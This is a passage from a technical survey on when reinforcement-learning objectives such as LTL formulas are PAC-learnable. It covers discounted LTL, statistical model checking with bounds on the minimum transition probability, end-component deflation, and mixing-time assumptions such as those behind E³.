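Learning to satisfy a finitary formula is a fixed-length task, because an automaton can read the labels of the run and accept or reject within H steps. In the product of this automaton with the MDP, the learner receives a reward of 1 on acceptance and 0 otherwise, so its expected total reward is the probability of satisfying the formula. An existing algorithm for fixed-length rewards then gives the PAC guarantee. The size of the automaton may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and the number of samples needed grows with that size.

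For the other direction, Yang and colleagues look for a run that repeats a loop forever, where leaving the loop after any number of laps could still change the verdict. For example, a run that circles through A forever satisfies "visit A infinitely often", but after any lap it could turn off into a region without A and violate the formula. A run that circles forever without reaching *goal* violates F *goal*, but a single visit to *goal* would satisfy it.

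Every formula that is not finitary has such a run. Any such formula translates into a deterministic automaton. If no accepting cycle in this automaton led to a rejecting one, and no rejecting cycle led to an accepting one, then the first state a run reached on any cycle would determine whether the run satisfies the formula. Every run reaches such a state within as many steps as the automaton has states, so the formula would be finitary.

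The loop then becomes an MDP in which the learner picks one of two actions at the end of each lap. Either action leaves the loop with probability p and otherwise starts another lap. One action leads out to a region where the run satisfies the formula, and the other to a region where it does not. Satisfying the formula now means reaching the first region, so the bound ln(2δ)/ln(1−p) applies.

Yang and colleagues also tested the prediction on 15 combinations of published reward constructions and standard learning algorithms. On the two-action reachability task, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and counted how many samples an algorithm needed to return a policy within 0.1 of the optimum nine times out of ten. The number rose steeply as p fell, and the results were similar in a small grid world. The experiment shows that methods in use do not avoid the dependence on p, but not that typical tasks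 are this hard, since one of the environments is the counterexample itself.

### A condition for objectives with graded scores

Many objectives give a run a numerical score instead of classing it as a success or failure. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives Are PAC-Learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) show that both kinds of objective are PAC-learnable if they are uniformly continuous. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a number H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

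The proof cuts each run off after H steps and continues it in an arbitrary fixed way, for example by repeating one state and action forever. The score of this artificial run is within ε of the true score and depends only on the first H steps, so the learner can treat it as a reward received at step H. A policy that is ε-optimal for this reward is 3ε-optimal for the original objective, because the cut-off can change the values of the learned policy and the best policy by up to ε each.

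Discounted reward meets the condition. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, runs that agree for the first 459 steps differ by at most 1 in total discounted reward. Long-run average reward fails it, because a run with any finite beginning can still have any average. An LTL formula scores each run 0 or 1, so scores within 0.5 of each other are equal, and the formula meets the condition exactly when it is finitary.

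Continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues construct a learnable objective that is not continuous, though they know of no such objective in earlier work. The theorem also guarantees very little about efficiency, because the reward at step H can depend on the whole history and the proof therefore treats every history as a separate state. With four states, two actions and H = 459, there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ histories.

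### Why a discounted reward does not rescue the guarantee

Many practical methods translate a formula into rewards and run a standard algorithm for discounted reward. The PAC guarantee then holds for the rewards, and it carries over to the formula only if a policy that is good for the rewards is also good for the formula.

Littman and colleagues show how this can fail with simple rewards. The task is to reach a goal without touching a bad state. One action passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The other avoids bad states with probability 1−p, but with probability p it gets stuck in one forever. Only the second action can succeed. Let reaching the goal give a reward of 1, let each step in a bad state carry a penalty of r, and let γ = 0.8. When p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the second action the better one. When p = 0.3, no value of r does, because raising r lowers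 the second action's expected return more than the first's.

One bit of memory fixes this example, since the reward can then penalise only the first visit to a bad state. But Alur and colleagues prove that no amount of memory is enough in general. For some sets of states and actions, every discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, favours the wrong policy under some transition probabilities.

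Their proof uses a variant of the queue example in which the gamble succeeds with an adjustable probability. Fix any reward and any γ.

- If the gamble always succeeds and the queue is closed, only the gamble reaches *goal*. The reward must therefore rank it above waiting forever, by some margin.
- Discounting makes everything after some step t almost irrelevant to that margin.
- Now open the queue, but with an exit so rare that the learner is almost certainly still waiting at step t. The reward for joining hardly changes, although joining now reaches *goal* with probability 1.
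- Finally, let the gamble fail very occasionally. It still earns more reward, but it is now the worse way to reach *goal*.

In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) give a reward in the automaton's accepting states and use one discount factor there and another elsewhere. They report that a policy that maximises this discounted reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the LTL formula, and that learning converges to such a policy. Alur and colleagues point out that the result holds only for discount factors close enough to 1, and how close depends on the transition probabilities. The 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues proves that the discounted objective itself is PAC-learnable for any fixed factors. However, a user who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't be sure that maximising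 this objective also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

Changing the MDP as well as the reward does not help much. Alur and colleagues consider translations that build a new MDP and simulate it with at most one real transition per step, without knowing the transition probabilities P. An error of d in the real probabilities then causes an error of at most d in the new ones. If near-optimal policies for the new task were always near-optimal for the old one, safety would be as robust to these errors as discounted reward is, and it is not. They leave open whether a translation that uses an unbounded number of real transitions per step could work. Long-run average reward can express reachability and safety exactly, but it has no PAC guarantee either.

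### Weaker promises and deadlines

A guarantee becomes possible if the user drops a premise of the impossibility argument. The first premise is that the learner must reach any requested ε after a number of samples known in advance. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm that instead takes a time budget and returns a policy and whatever ε it can justify. This ε may be 1, which is uninformative when the values are probabilities. Another weaker guarantee is convergence in the limit.

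The user can also change the objective so that the distant future no longer matters, most simply by setting a deadline. "Reach *goal* within H steps" is finitary, so it has a full PAC guarantee, and Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that finite-horizon tasks are often sufficient in practice. However, the user must choose H, and if it is too small, the guarantee is still correct but applies to a policy the user does not want. In the original queue example, where the gamble succeeds half the time, joining the queue is better than gambling only if H is at least 70 when p = 0.01, or at least 6,933 when p = 0.0001.

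Deadlines also make some different LTL formulas equivalent. G F A requires the robot to return to A again and again, while F G A requires it to stay at A from some point on. If a run has a last step, both formulas require only that the robot be at A on that step.

### Discounted LTL

Discounting the formula itself is a more gradual change. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, keep the syntax of LTL but attach a discount factor λ < 1 to each temporal operator. A run then has a score between 0 and 1:

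- F_λ *goal* has the score λⁿ if the run first reaches *goal* at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- G_λ *safe* has the score 1 − λⁿ if the run first leaves *safe* at step n, and 1 if it never does.
- "Not" turns a score x into 1 − x, "or" takes the larger of two scores and "and" takes the smaller.

The value of a policy is its expected score. In the two-state example, a policy that always takes the risky action has an expected score of 1 − pλ/(1 − λ(1−p)) for G_λ *safe*.

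| p | G *safe*, undiscounted | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.910 | 0.091 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value no longer jumps, so if the exit is too rare to notice, the risky action is also nearly optimal. A learner that picks it therefore satisfies the PAC guarantee.

The PAC proof cuts runs off after T steps, where T is at least ln ε/ln λ and λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. Runs that agree up to that point have scores within ε of each other. For ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.99, T is 299. This is also the number of tries needed to notice an exit of probability 0.01, because the same formula gives the number of tries when the exit probability is 1−λ.

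Apart from learnability, Alur and colleagues (2023) defend discounting as a better match for some intentions. Ordinary LTL gives the same score to reaching a target tomorrow and reaching it in a thousand years. It also scores two actions that eventually fail the same, even if one fails at once and the other lasts a million steps. Discounted LTL gives higher scores to early success and late failure. If all operators share one discount factor, a finite automaton can produce rewards whose discounted sum equals the formula's score exactly. Standard algorithms then apply, and some optimal policy needs only finite memory.

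With several discount factors, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. Alur and colleagues give a task in which a run waits for a random time, and the policy then chooses how long to stay in a second state before moving to a third. The two parts of the formula are discounted at different rates, so the best length of stay grows with the length of the wait, and the policy has to store a number with no upper limit. A finite-memory policy within ε of the optimum always exists. But when they wrote the paper, no one knew an algorithm for computing an optimal policy, even with all transition probabilities given.

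Perez and colleagues object that discounted LTL has "significantly different semantics" from the original logic, and one of Alur and colleagues' examples supports them. In LTL, no run satisfies "always p, and at some point not p". In the discounted version with λ = 0.99, a run in which p holds for 69 steps and then stops scores almost 0.5, because p fails late enough to reduce the penalty but early enough to still earn credit. A learner would therefore aim for such a run.

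The change of meaning also affects formulas without any conflict. In the queue example, the discounted version of F *goal* ranks gambling and joining the same way discounted reward does, so the user must again know p to make it pick the policy most likely to reach *goal*. For p = 10⁻⁶, a learner may return the risky action with a discounted score of 0.9999, although the run will leave *safe* with probability 1, after a million steps on average. That is acceptable if the machine will be scrapped after a thousand steps, but it violates a requirement never to leave *safe*.

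Littman and colleagues had proposed a related logic, geometric LTL, in which each operator expires with a fixed probability at every step. "Always safe" then means safe until a random deadline. The two logics agree for this single operator, since 1 − λⁿ is the probability that the deadline arrives within n steps if its chance of arriving at each step is 1 − λ. Geometric LTL is also PAC-learnable, by Yang and colleagues' continuity condition. Alur and colleagues criticise geometric LTL because the meaning of nested operators is unclear.

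### Assuming something about the MDP

Perez and colleagues prefer to keep the objective and drop the premise that p can be arbitrarily small. They think the numbers of states and actions do not fully capture the complexity of an MDP's dynamics, so a sample bound should be allowed to depend on something else too. Jothimurugan and colleagues list assumptions that restore PAC guarantees for LTL: a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, a mixing time, knowledge of which transitions are possible, or a bound on how long runs take.

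Each of these keeps the original meaning of "forever", but the guarantee holds only if an assumption about the environment is true. In the two-state example, suppose the user tells the learner that every non-zero probability is at least 0.01. After trying an action 299 times without an exit, the learner can then call it safe with 95 per cent confidence. But if the true exit probability is 10⁻⁶, the risky action passes this test 99.97 per cent of the time.

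## The minimum transition probability

The minimum transition probability, p_min, is the smallest non-zero value of P(s, a, s′) in the MDP. In the queue example with p = 0.01, it is 0.01, because the other non-zero probabilities are 0.5, 0.99 and 1. A learner needs only a positive lower bound on p_min, although a smaller bound requires more samples.

Such a number turns the rare-exit calculation from the two-state example into a test. If an action could lead out of a set of states, n tries would all miss the exit with probability at most (1−p_min)ⁿ, which falls to a chosen tolerance δ_T when

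n ≥ ln δ_T / ln(1−p_min).

For p_min = 0.01 and δ_T = 10⁻⁶, the right-hand side is 13.816/0.01005 = 1,374.6, so after 1,375 tries without an exit, the learner may conclude that no exit exists.

Reaching this conclusion takes far fewer samples than measuring an exit probability. To estimate an exit probability to within 0.01 with the same tolerance, the one-sided Hoeffding inequality requires 69,078 samples. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/p_min for the test and to 1/p_min² for an estimate to within p_min.

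### Black box and grey box

The algorithms built on this test come from statistical model checking, which uses simulation to estimate how likely a system is to meet a specification. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) assumes reset access and uses variants of the black-box and grey-box settings. Its black-box learner is also given a lower bound on p_min. Its grey-box learner is given this bound and the number of successors of each state-action pair, but not which states they are.

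Kueffner and colleagues point out that this becomes equivalent to knowing all the possible transitions once the learner has seen, for each state-action pair, as many different successors as that pair has.

### Why upper bounds can get stuck

To stop with a guarantee, a learner needs an upper bound on the best probability of reaching the target as well as a lower one. Bounded value iteration computes both. The lower bound L(s) starts at 1 in target states and 0 elsewhere, and the upper bound U(s) starts at 1 everywhere. Each sweep updates every other state by

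L(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) L(s′)

U(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) U(s′).

The true value always lies between the lower and upper bounds, so the procedure can stop when they differ by less than ε in the starting state. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), popular model checkers computed only the lower bound until about a decade ago. They had no sound stopping rule and could stop far from the true value.

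The lower bound converges to the true value, but the upper bound may not. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, give an example with two states, m₁ and m₂. Action a leads from m₁ to m₂, action b leads back, and the best way out of the pair reaches the target with probability 0.5, so both states have the value 0.5. But the upper bounds U(m₁) and U(m₂) stay at 1, because each state has an action leading to the other, whose upper bound is also 1. More generally, if both upper bounds equal x, each sweep replaces x by max(x, 0.5), which leaves any x between 0.5 and 1 unchanged.

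The two states and the actions a and b form an end component. In general, an end component consists of a non-empty set of states R and a non-empty set of actions B with two properties:

- No action in B can lead out of R.
- A run can get from any state in R to any other using only actions in B.

A run may still be able to leave R through actions outside B. In the queue example, *pit* with its only action is an end component, and U(*pit*) stays at 1 because the only successor of *pit* is itself. *Queue* is not an end component, because waiting can lead to *goal*.

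Only end components can prevent the bounds from converging. Under any policy, a run eventually stays in some end component with probability 1, so if the bounds there are correct, repeated sweeps propagate them to all other states.

There are two ways to correct the bounds. Brázdil and colleagues collapse an end component into a single state that keeps only the actions outside B. Ashok and colleagues keep the states but "deflate" them, lowering U throughout the component to the upper bound of the best action that leaves it. In the two-state example, this sets both bounds to 0.5 at once. If a component has neither a target state nor an exit, deflating sets U to 0.

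Both methods first have to find the end components. A graph algorithm does this in a known MDP. In a black-box MDP, the learner can never observe that an action has no exit, so it has to rely on the test based on p_min.

### The 2019 algorithm step by step

The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues works in rounds:

1. Run a batch of simulations from the starting state, choosing actions at random in the first round and actions with the highest upper bound later. Count how often each successor follows each state-action pair. End a simulation when it reaches the target or loops in a set that passes the end-component test.
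2. Compute a tolerance δ_T for each transition.
3. Compute a cautious lower estimate of each transition probability.
4. Reset L and U and run bounded value iteration with these estimates.
5. After each sweep, look for end components among the observed transitions. Deflate those in which the learner has tried every pair that seems to stay inside often enough to pass the test.
6. Stop if U − L is below ε in the starting state. Otherwise start the next round.

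In step 2, round i receives δ/2ⁱ of the permitted failure probability, and these shares add up to δ. The algorithm then splits the share evenly over all transitions. It doesn't know how many there are, but a pair can have at most 1/p_min successors, because each has a probability of at least p_min. With N state-action pairs in the visited states, this gives

δ_T = (δ/2ⁱ) · p_min / N.

For δ = 0.1, p_min = 0.01 and 500 pairs, the first round has δ_T = 0.05 × 0.01/500 = 10⁻⁶. Each pair in a suspected end component therefore needs 1,375 samples. Counts carry over between simulations, so the learner does not have to collect these samples in a single visit. Halving δ_T adds only 69 samples per pair.

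For step 3, suppose the learner has tried a pair n times and state t followed k times. The lower estimate of the probability of t is

q(t) = max(0, k/n − c), where c = √(ln(1/δ_T)/(2n)).

These estimates add up to less than 1. Step 4 accounts for the missing probability by assuming the worst for the lower bound and the best for the upper bound:

L(s, a) = Σ q(t) L(t)

U(s, a) = Σ q(t) U(t) + 1 − Σ q(t).

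Ashok and colleagues illustrate this with an action that leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. Suppose one of five samples reaches the target, four reach the dead end, and δ_T = 0.1. Then c is 0.48, and the lower estimates are 0 for the target and 0.32 for the dead end. Since the dead end has probability at least 0.32, the upper bound on reaching the target already drops from 1 to 0.68. After 500 samples, c is below 0.05 and the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

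The same procedure can handle LTL objectives if the learner runs it on the product of the MDP and the automaton. The product has the same p_min as the MDP because the automaton adds no randomness. Brázdil and colleagues treat an end component as a target if a run can stay inside it and satisfy the automaton's acceptance condition.

### How unseen successors slow the black box

The queue example shows how much the missing probability can cost. Suppose exactly one wait in 100 has led to *goal*, and let δ_T = 10⁻⁶. The lower estimates are 0.01 − c for *goal* and 0.99 − c for staying in *queue*. Repeated sweeps bring the lower bound for *queue* to the solution of L = (0.01 − c) + (0.99 − c)L, which is

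L = (0.01 − c)/(0.01 + c).

A black-box learner must allow for an unseen successor that is a dead end. It can lose up to 2c of probability to that successor at every wait, and a run waits about 100 times. A grey-box learner is told that there are only two successors, so it assigns the missing probability to the worse one, which is *queue* itself. Its equation is L = (0.01 − c) + (0.99 + c)L, whose solution is exactly 1 whenever c is below 0.01.

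| Waits observed | Lower bound, black box | Lower bound, grey box |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.95 | 1 |

The grey-box bound jumps to 1 after 69,078 waits. A graph algorithm would reach 1 after fewer waits, because observing both successors is enough to establish that the queue cannot trap a run.

The black-box learner could get the same benefit from p_min. After 1,375 waits, it is unlikely to have missed any particular successor. But the update in step 4 does not use this fact, and the 2019 algorithm applies the test only to end components.

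### What the guarantee covers

The user can stop the algorithm at any time and get an interval, but it may still be as wide as [0, 1]. Ashok and colleagues prove that a variant with slightly wider confidence intervals reaches any requested ε, but they leave open whether the version they tested always does.

One step in their correctness proof derives the reliability of the end-component test from the probability estimates, using an inequality that fails for small p_min. At p_min = 0.01, the inequality would require 0.0001 to be greater than 0.005. The step can be repaired with the bound (1−p_min)ⁿ, which justifies the test directly, provided that part of δ is reserved for the tests.

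The convergence proof also gives, in advance, a sufficient number of samples, but it is far too large to use. For the four-state queue example with ε = 0.1, the number has more than 5,900 digits. The interval computed from the data can be narrow after millions of samples because it depends on the MDP's actual structure, while the advance bound has to cover the worst possible structure.

Some of this requirement is unavoidable, because a sequence of steps can be much less likely than any single step, whose probability is at least p_min. For example, suppose a route has ten steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.01 and otherwise sends the run back to the beginning. The run reaches the end with probability 1, but takes more than 10²⁰ steps on average, even though p_min is 0.01.

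### From 2014 to 2019

The 2014 paper by Brázdil and colleagues contains the first statistical model checking method for reachability without a deadline in MDPs. Besides a lower bound on p_min, the learner has to know upper bounds on the number of states and on the number of actions per state. The method builds on delayed Q-learning. It collects m successors of a state-action pair, averages their current bounds and only then updates the pair. The required m is

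m = ln(6SA(1 + SA/ε̄)/δ) / (2ε̄²),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε̄ is the accuracy of a single update. This accuracy has to be so fine that m becomes astronomically large.

The method's test for end components is just as computationally demanding. It runs one simulation for 3i³ steps and collects the state-action pairs that occur more than i times. For two states with two actions each, p_min = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, the 2014 bound requires i to be about 245,000, so the simulation takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps, or more than a year at a billion steps per second. With the same p_min and tolerance, the counting test needs five samples per pair.

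Brázdil and colleagues tested only the version of their approach for known MDPs. Their 2024 rewrite corrects a lemma in the analysis of the sampling version. In the original proof, they applied a Chernoff bound, which requires independent variables, to variables that depend on one another. They also concluded that the algorithm eventually follows a near-optimal policy, which may never happen. They found similar errors in the original analysis of delayed Q-learning, and their new argument repairs that proof too.

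Ashok and colleagues tested their algorithm on 16 combinations of a model and a property, allowing 30 minutes for each. Eleven used MDPs, and the others used stochastic games, in which an opponent controls some of the states. The table shows the width of the final interval for five of the MDPs. The last column shows how many steps the 2014 method would need before its first update.

| Model | States | Width, grey box | Width, black box | 2014 method |
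|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 | 10³³⁸ |
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 | 10¹⁸⁰¹ |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.059 | 10⁵⁹⁹⁸ |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 | 10⁹⁹⁴⁷ |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 | 10¹²⁹⁴³⁰ |

For comparison, the universe is about 10²⁶ nanoseconds old. The count for the consensus model corresponds to an update accuracy of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸ under the formula for m.

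In the black-box setting, the width fell below 0.1 in six of the 16 cases and stayed at 1 in five others. In the grey-box setting, it fell below 0.1 within six minutes in 14 cases, and below 0.01 within 30 minutes in 15. The wlan-0 model resembles the queue. Its true value is 1, which the grey-box version found exactly, while the black-box lower bound was still 0.13 after 30 minutes.

Known structure does not always help this much. In an additional test on a 41-state Markov chain (an MDP without choices), the grey-box interval still ran from 0.11 to 0.99 after 30 minutes, while the true value was 0.7.

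These widths may also be somewhat too small. Kueffner and colleagues found that the original program distributed the permitted failure probability incorrectly, so they wrote their own version for comparison.

### Long-run average reward

*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to long-run average reward (mean payoff). Its black-box learner again needs only a lower bound on p_min.

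The algorithm reduces the problem to reachability. Every run ends up in an end component, so the algorithm estimates the best average reward within each component it has found. If this average lies between 0.3 and 0.4, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm adds an action "stay" to each state of the component. This action leads to a "good" state with probability 0.3, to a "bad" state with probability 0.6 and to an "undecided" state with probability 0.1. The highest probability of reaching "good" is a lower bound on the long-run average reward, and the highest probability of reaching "good" or "undecided" is an upper bound. The upper bound must still be deflated, because otherwise the option of moving around inside the component would keep it at 1.

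Within 30 minutes, the black-box algorithm found an interval no wider than 0.1 for nine of 15 MDPs. One of the others, a model called virus, consists of a single end component with 809 states and has a true value of 0. Its upper bound was still 0.53 after 30 minutes.

Agarwal and colleagues also applied the grey-box update in the black-box setting, assuming that the learner has seen all successors of a state-action pair after sampling it n times. This assumption increases the failure probability by at most (1−p_min)ⁿ per transition, which is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for p_min = 0.05 and n = 200. With this change, all 15 intervals shrank to about 0.01 in less than 11 minutes, and the upper bound for virus fell to 0.008.

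However, the stated confidence of 90 per cent lacks a valid proof because, according to Kueffner and colleagues, the paper uses the whole δ again in every round. They found no case in which programs with this flaw fail reliably, which they attribute to the programs' very conservative Hoeffding intervals.

### Confidence sequences

In June 2026, Kueffner and colleagues changed the order in which the learner divides δ. The 2019 algorithm splits it first over rounds and then over transitions. The newer one splits it first over state-action pairs and then gives each pair intervals that are valid at every sample size. The learner can therefore update its bounds after every observation and use the better bounds to guide the next simulation.

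For each state-action pair, their best method keeps every distribution over successors that the data have not yet ruled out, instead of estimating individual transition probabilities. It then finds the lowest and highest expected values of the next state among these distributions. This avoids splitting δ further among a pair's successors.

Kueffner and colleagues compared the methods by dividing the number of samples each used on a model by the number the best method used, then averaging these ratios over all models. The average was 1.3 for the new method and 50 for the corrected 2019 algorithm. Better intervals explain only part of the difference. With Hoeffding intervals and separate rounds, the average was 22 when round i was allowed an error probability of δ/2ⁱ. It fell to 6.8 when the rounds were closer together and this probability shrank more slowly, in proportion to 1/i².

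All these tests used the grey-box setting. For the black-box setting, Kueffner and colleagues suggest using part of δ to learn the structure first. The learner samples until its lower bounds on the probabilities of the successors it has seen add up to more than 1 − p_min. An unseen successor would have a probability of at least p_min and bring the total above 1, so if the bounds hold, the learner has seen every successor. With Hoeffding bounds, this takes 276,311 samples for a state-action pair with two successors and an error probability of 10⁻⁶ per bound. Tighter bounds require fewer samples, but the learner still has to know p_min.

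### When the declared bound is wrong

Suppose the user declares that p_min is at least 0.01, but the exit from the queue has probability 0.0001. The chance that 1,375 waits all miss the exit is

0.9999¹³⁷⁵ ≈ 0.87.

The test was supposed to fail once in a million times, but here it fails almost nine times in ten.

The learner then wrongly treats *queue* as an end component with no exit, and deflating sets U(*queue*) to 0. Suppose it has also gambled 3,000 times, reaching *goal* half the time, and joined the queue a few dozen times. Its interval for *start* is then about 0.45 to 0.55. With ε = 0.1, it stops, reports a best value near 0.5 and recommends the gamble, although joining the queue reaches *goal* with probability 1.

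Waiting longer would eventually reveal the exit, but the chance of missing it is still 37 per cent after 10,000 waits. With the correct bound of 0.0001, the test would have required 138,149 waits.

### Why the data cannot supply the bound

The probability of the rarest transition the learner has seen gives only an upper bound on p_min, since some unseen transition may be rarer. The data can refute a declared lower bound on p_min, for example if a transition is clearly rarer than the bound allows, but cannot confirm it.

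No rule can take n samples and return a positive number that is, with high probability, a valid lower bound on p_min in every MDP. Suppose such a rule exists. For any particular MDP, there is a positive number q so small that the rule returns more than q at least 99 per cent of the time. Now suppose one action in that MDP is given a new successor with a probability η below q. If η is also small enough, n samples will miss the new transition at least 99 per cent of the time, and the data will then look as they did before. The rule therefore still returns more than q at least 98 per cent of the time. But p_min is now at most η, so the returned number is not a valid lower bound.

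A learner can work through ever smaller guesses at p_min, but no finite amount of data tells it when a guess is small enough.

### How much the assumption asks for

The user must therefore get the bound from somewhere other than the samples. Ashok and colleagues call this a "relatively light assumption in many realistic scenarios", following a 2016 paper by Daca and colleagues. They note that bounds on the reaction rates are typically known in chemical reaction systems. For models in the language of PRISM, a widely used model checker, the user can find a bound in the model's description without constructing all its states.

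The chemical example is the more convincing of the two for an unknown environment, because scientists can know a range for a rate without knowing its value. Someone who can read p_min in a PRISM file can also read the other probabilities. Sampling can still help if the model is too large to analyse in full, but the MDP is then known. Kueffner and colleagues say that the main reason to use statistical methods on MDPs is lack of knowledge about the model, whereas for Markov chains it is usually the model's size.

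Reinforcement learning researchers object that p_min is a property of the transition function P, which the learner is not supposed to know. A lower bound on p_min also covers every action in every state, including states that nobody has visited. A robot's user would have to rule out a one-in-a-million failure in a corridor the robot has never entered. To be safe, the user could declare 10⁻⁶, but the test would then take about 13.8 million samples for each state-action pair in a suspected end component. A single transition this unlikely anywhere in the MDP makes that many samples necessary for every such pair, even if the transition has no effect on the task.

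The grey-box assumption may be easier to justify when rare failures are the main concern. Kueffner and colleagues quote a 2020 paper by Bazille and colleagues, which argues that a lower bound on the transition probabilities is hard to obtain when they depend on uncertain forces such as error rates, although the possible transitions may be known. An engineer may know that a sensor can fail without knowing how often. Knowing that it can fail is enough to keep a learner from treating a state as inescapable when a sensor failure could lead out of it. Kueffner and colleagues still consider the grey box a slightly stronger assumption, because it requires information about every state-action pair, while the black box requires a single number for the whole MDP.

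## Mixing time and recurrence time

A lower bound on p_min limits how rare a single transition can be. Instead of this bound, the user can supply a number of steps T that is long enough for a run to show a policy's long-run behavior. A learner can then treat a task without a deadline much like a task of T steps. Researchers have defined T in several ways, and their definitions can give values that differ by orders of magnitude on the same process.

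### Ways to measure the delay

Fixing a memoryless policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain. The policy's mixing time is the smallest T such that, for every starting state, the distribution over states stays within ε of the long-run distribution from step T onward. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of states. Some theorems use the maximum mixing time over all policies.

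Kearns and Singh define mixing time using only reward. Their ε-return mixing time is the smallest T such that, for every T′ ≥ T and every starting state, the expected average reward over T′ steps is within ε of the long-run average.

An LTL task has no reward function, so Perez and colleagues look at the states a run keeps visiting. Under a given policy, a recurrent set is a set of states that a run cannot leave once it enters, and in which every state is reachable from every other. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1−ε, a run of T steps from the starting state visits every state of some recurrent set twice. The ε-recurrence time of an MDP is the maximum of this value over all deterministic memoryless policies.

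Three small chains show how far these measures can diverge:

- Queue: the run starts in *queue*, moves to *goal* with probability 0.01 per step and then stays there. *Goal* earns 1 per step.
- Shuttle: the run alternates between states a and b, and a earns 1.
- Lottery: at each step, whatever the current state, the run goes to *rare* with probability 0.01 and to *common* otherwise. It starts in *common*, and *rare* earns 1.

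| Chain (ε = 0.05) | Mixing time | Return mixing time | Recurrence time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 299 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Shuttle | none | 10 | 3 |
| Lottery | 1 | 20 | 473 |

In the queue, the chance of still waiting falls below 0.05 after 299 steps, and one more step gives a second visit to *goal*. The average reward over T steps takes longer to settle because it includes the roughly 100 steps spent waiting. Its shortfall is about 100/T, which falls to 0.05 at T = 2,000.

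The shuttle has no finite mixing time because its position after n steps depends on whether n is even or odd, however large n is. Its average reward still converges, and three steps are enough to visit both states twice. In the lottery, one step produces the long-run distribution exactly, but two visits to *rare* take hundreds of steps.

Kearns and Singh prove that a finite mixing time bounds the return mixing time. If rewards are at most 1 and, from step T on, the probability of each of the N states is within ε/N of its long-run value, then the return mixing time is at most 3T/ε. For the queue, this bound is 22,080 steps, eleven times the true return mixing time. The return mixing time can also be far shorter than the mixing time, for example when a policy quickly settles into a group of states with equal rewards but takes a long time to spread out among them.

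The maximum mixing time over all policies can easily be infinite. If a robot can move between two cells without error, a policy that alternates between them forever has no finite mixing time, because the distribution over the robot's position never settles. Gambling in the four-state queue example has no finite mixing time either, because it has no single long-run distribution. The recurrence time is finite in both cases. With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, it is 2 for gambling and 301 for joining the queue, so the recurrence time of that MDP, the larger of the two, is 301.

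### How E³ chooses between exploring and exploiting

Kearns and Singh built their algorithm E³, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit, around the return mixing time. For a given T, it competes with the best policy among those whose ε-return mixing time is at most T. It works as follows:

1. In an unknown state, take the action tried least often there.
2. Mark a state as known once every action has enough trials.
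3. In a known state, build a partial model from the known states and one extra state that stands for everything else. Compute two T-step plans in this model. One maximises reward, with no reward in the extra state, and the other maximises the probability of reaching the extra state.
4. If the reward plan comes within ε/2 of the best possible T-step average, follow it for T steps. Otherwise follow the exploration plan for T steps.

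One of the two plans always works. Suppose average rewards are at most 1, and take the best T-step policy in the real MDP. Its expected reward comes partly from runs that stay among known states and partly from runs that leave them. If no plan in the partial model comes within ε/2 of the best average, the runs that leave must contribute at least ε/2. Since no run averages more than 1, the policy leaves the known states within T steps with probability at least ε/2. With ε = 0.1, at least one exploration attempt in 20 reaches an unknown state on average. R-MAX makes the same choice implicitly, through its inflated values for unknown pairs.

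The learner does not need to be given the best possible average reward, because it can compute the exploration plan first and follow it whenever its chance of reaching the extra state is at least ε/2. When that chance is lower, the reward plan is guaranteed to be good enough.

The choice of T determines which policies E³ has to match. In the drifting environment with p = 0.001 and p′ = 0.0005, the late policy averages 2/3 in the long run, but its return mixing time is 8,889 steps for ε = 0.05. If the user sets T = 1,000, E³ is not guaranteed to match that policy. Kearns and Singh can also run E³ for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This removes T as an input, but the user still does not know when T has become large enough for the optimal policy.

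Kearns and Singh's bounds are polynomial, but of high degree. A state becomes known after on the order of (NT/ε)⁴ visits, and the total number of steps is on the order of N⁵T⁵/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling T multiplies this total by 32. They made no serious attempt to reduce the bounds, which they call "far too large" to claim practical relevance.

### What Fu and Topcu's method has to know

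Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, adapt this approach to LTL. Their learner tries to reach an end component of the product MDP in which a run can satisfy the formula. They define another delay, the ε-state-value mixing time, as the smallest T such that, from every state, the probability of reaching such a component within T steps is within ε of the probability of ever reaching one. The user must supply an upper bound on this time for the optimal policy.

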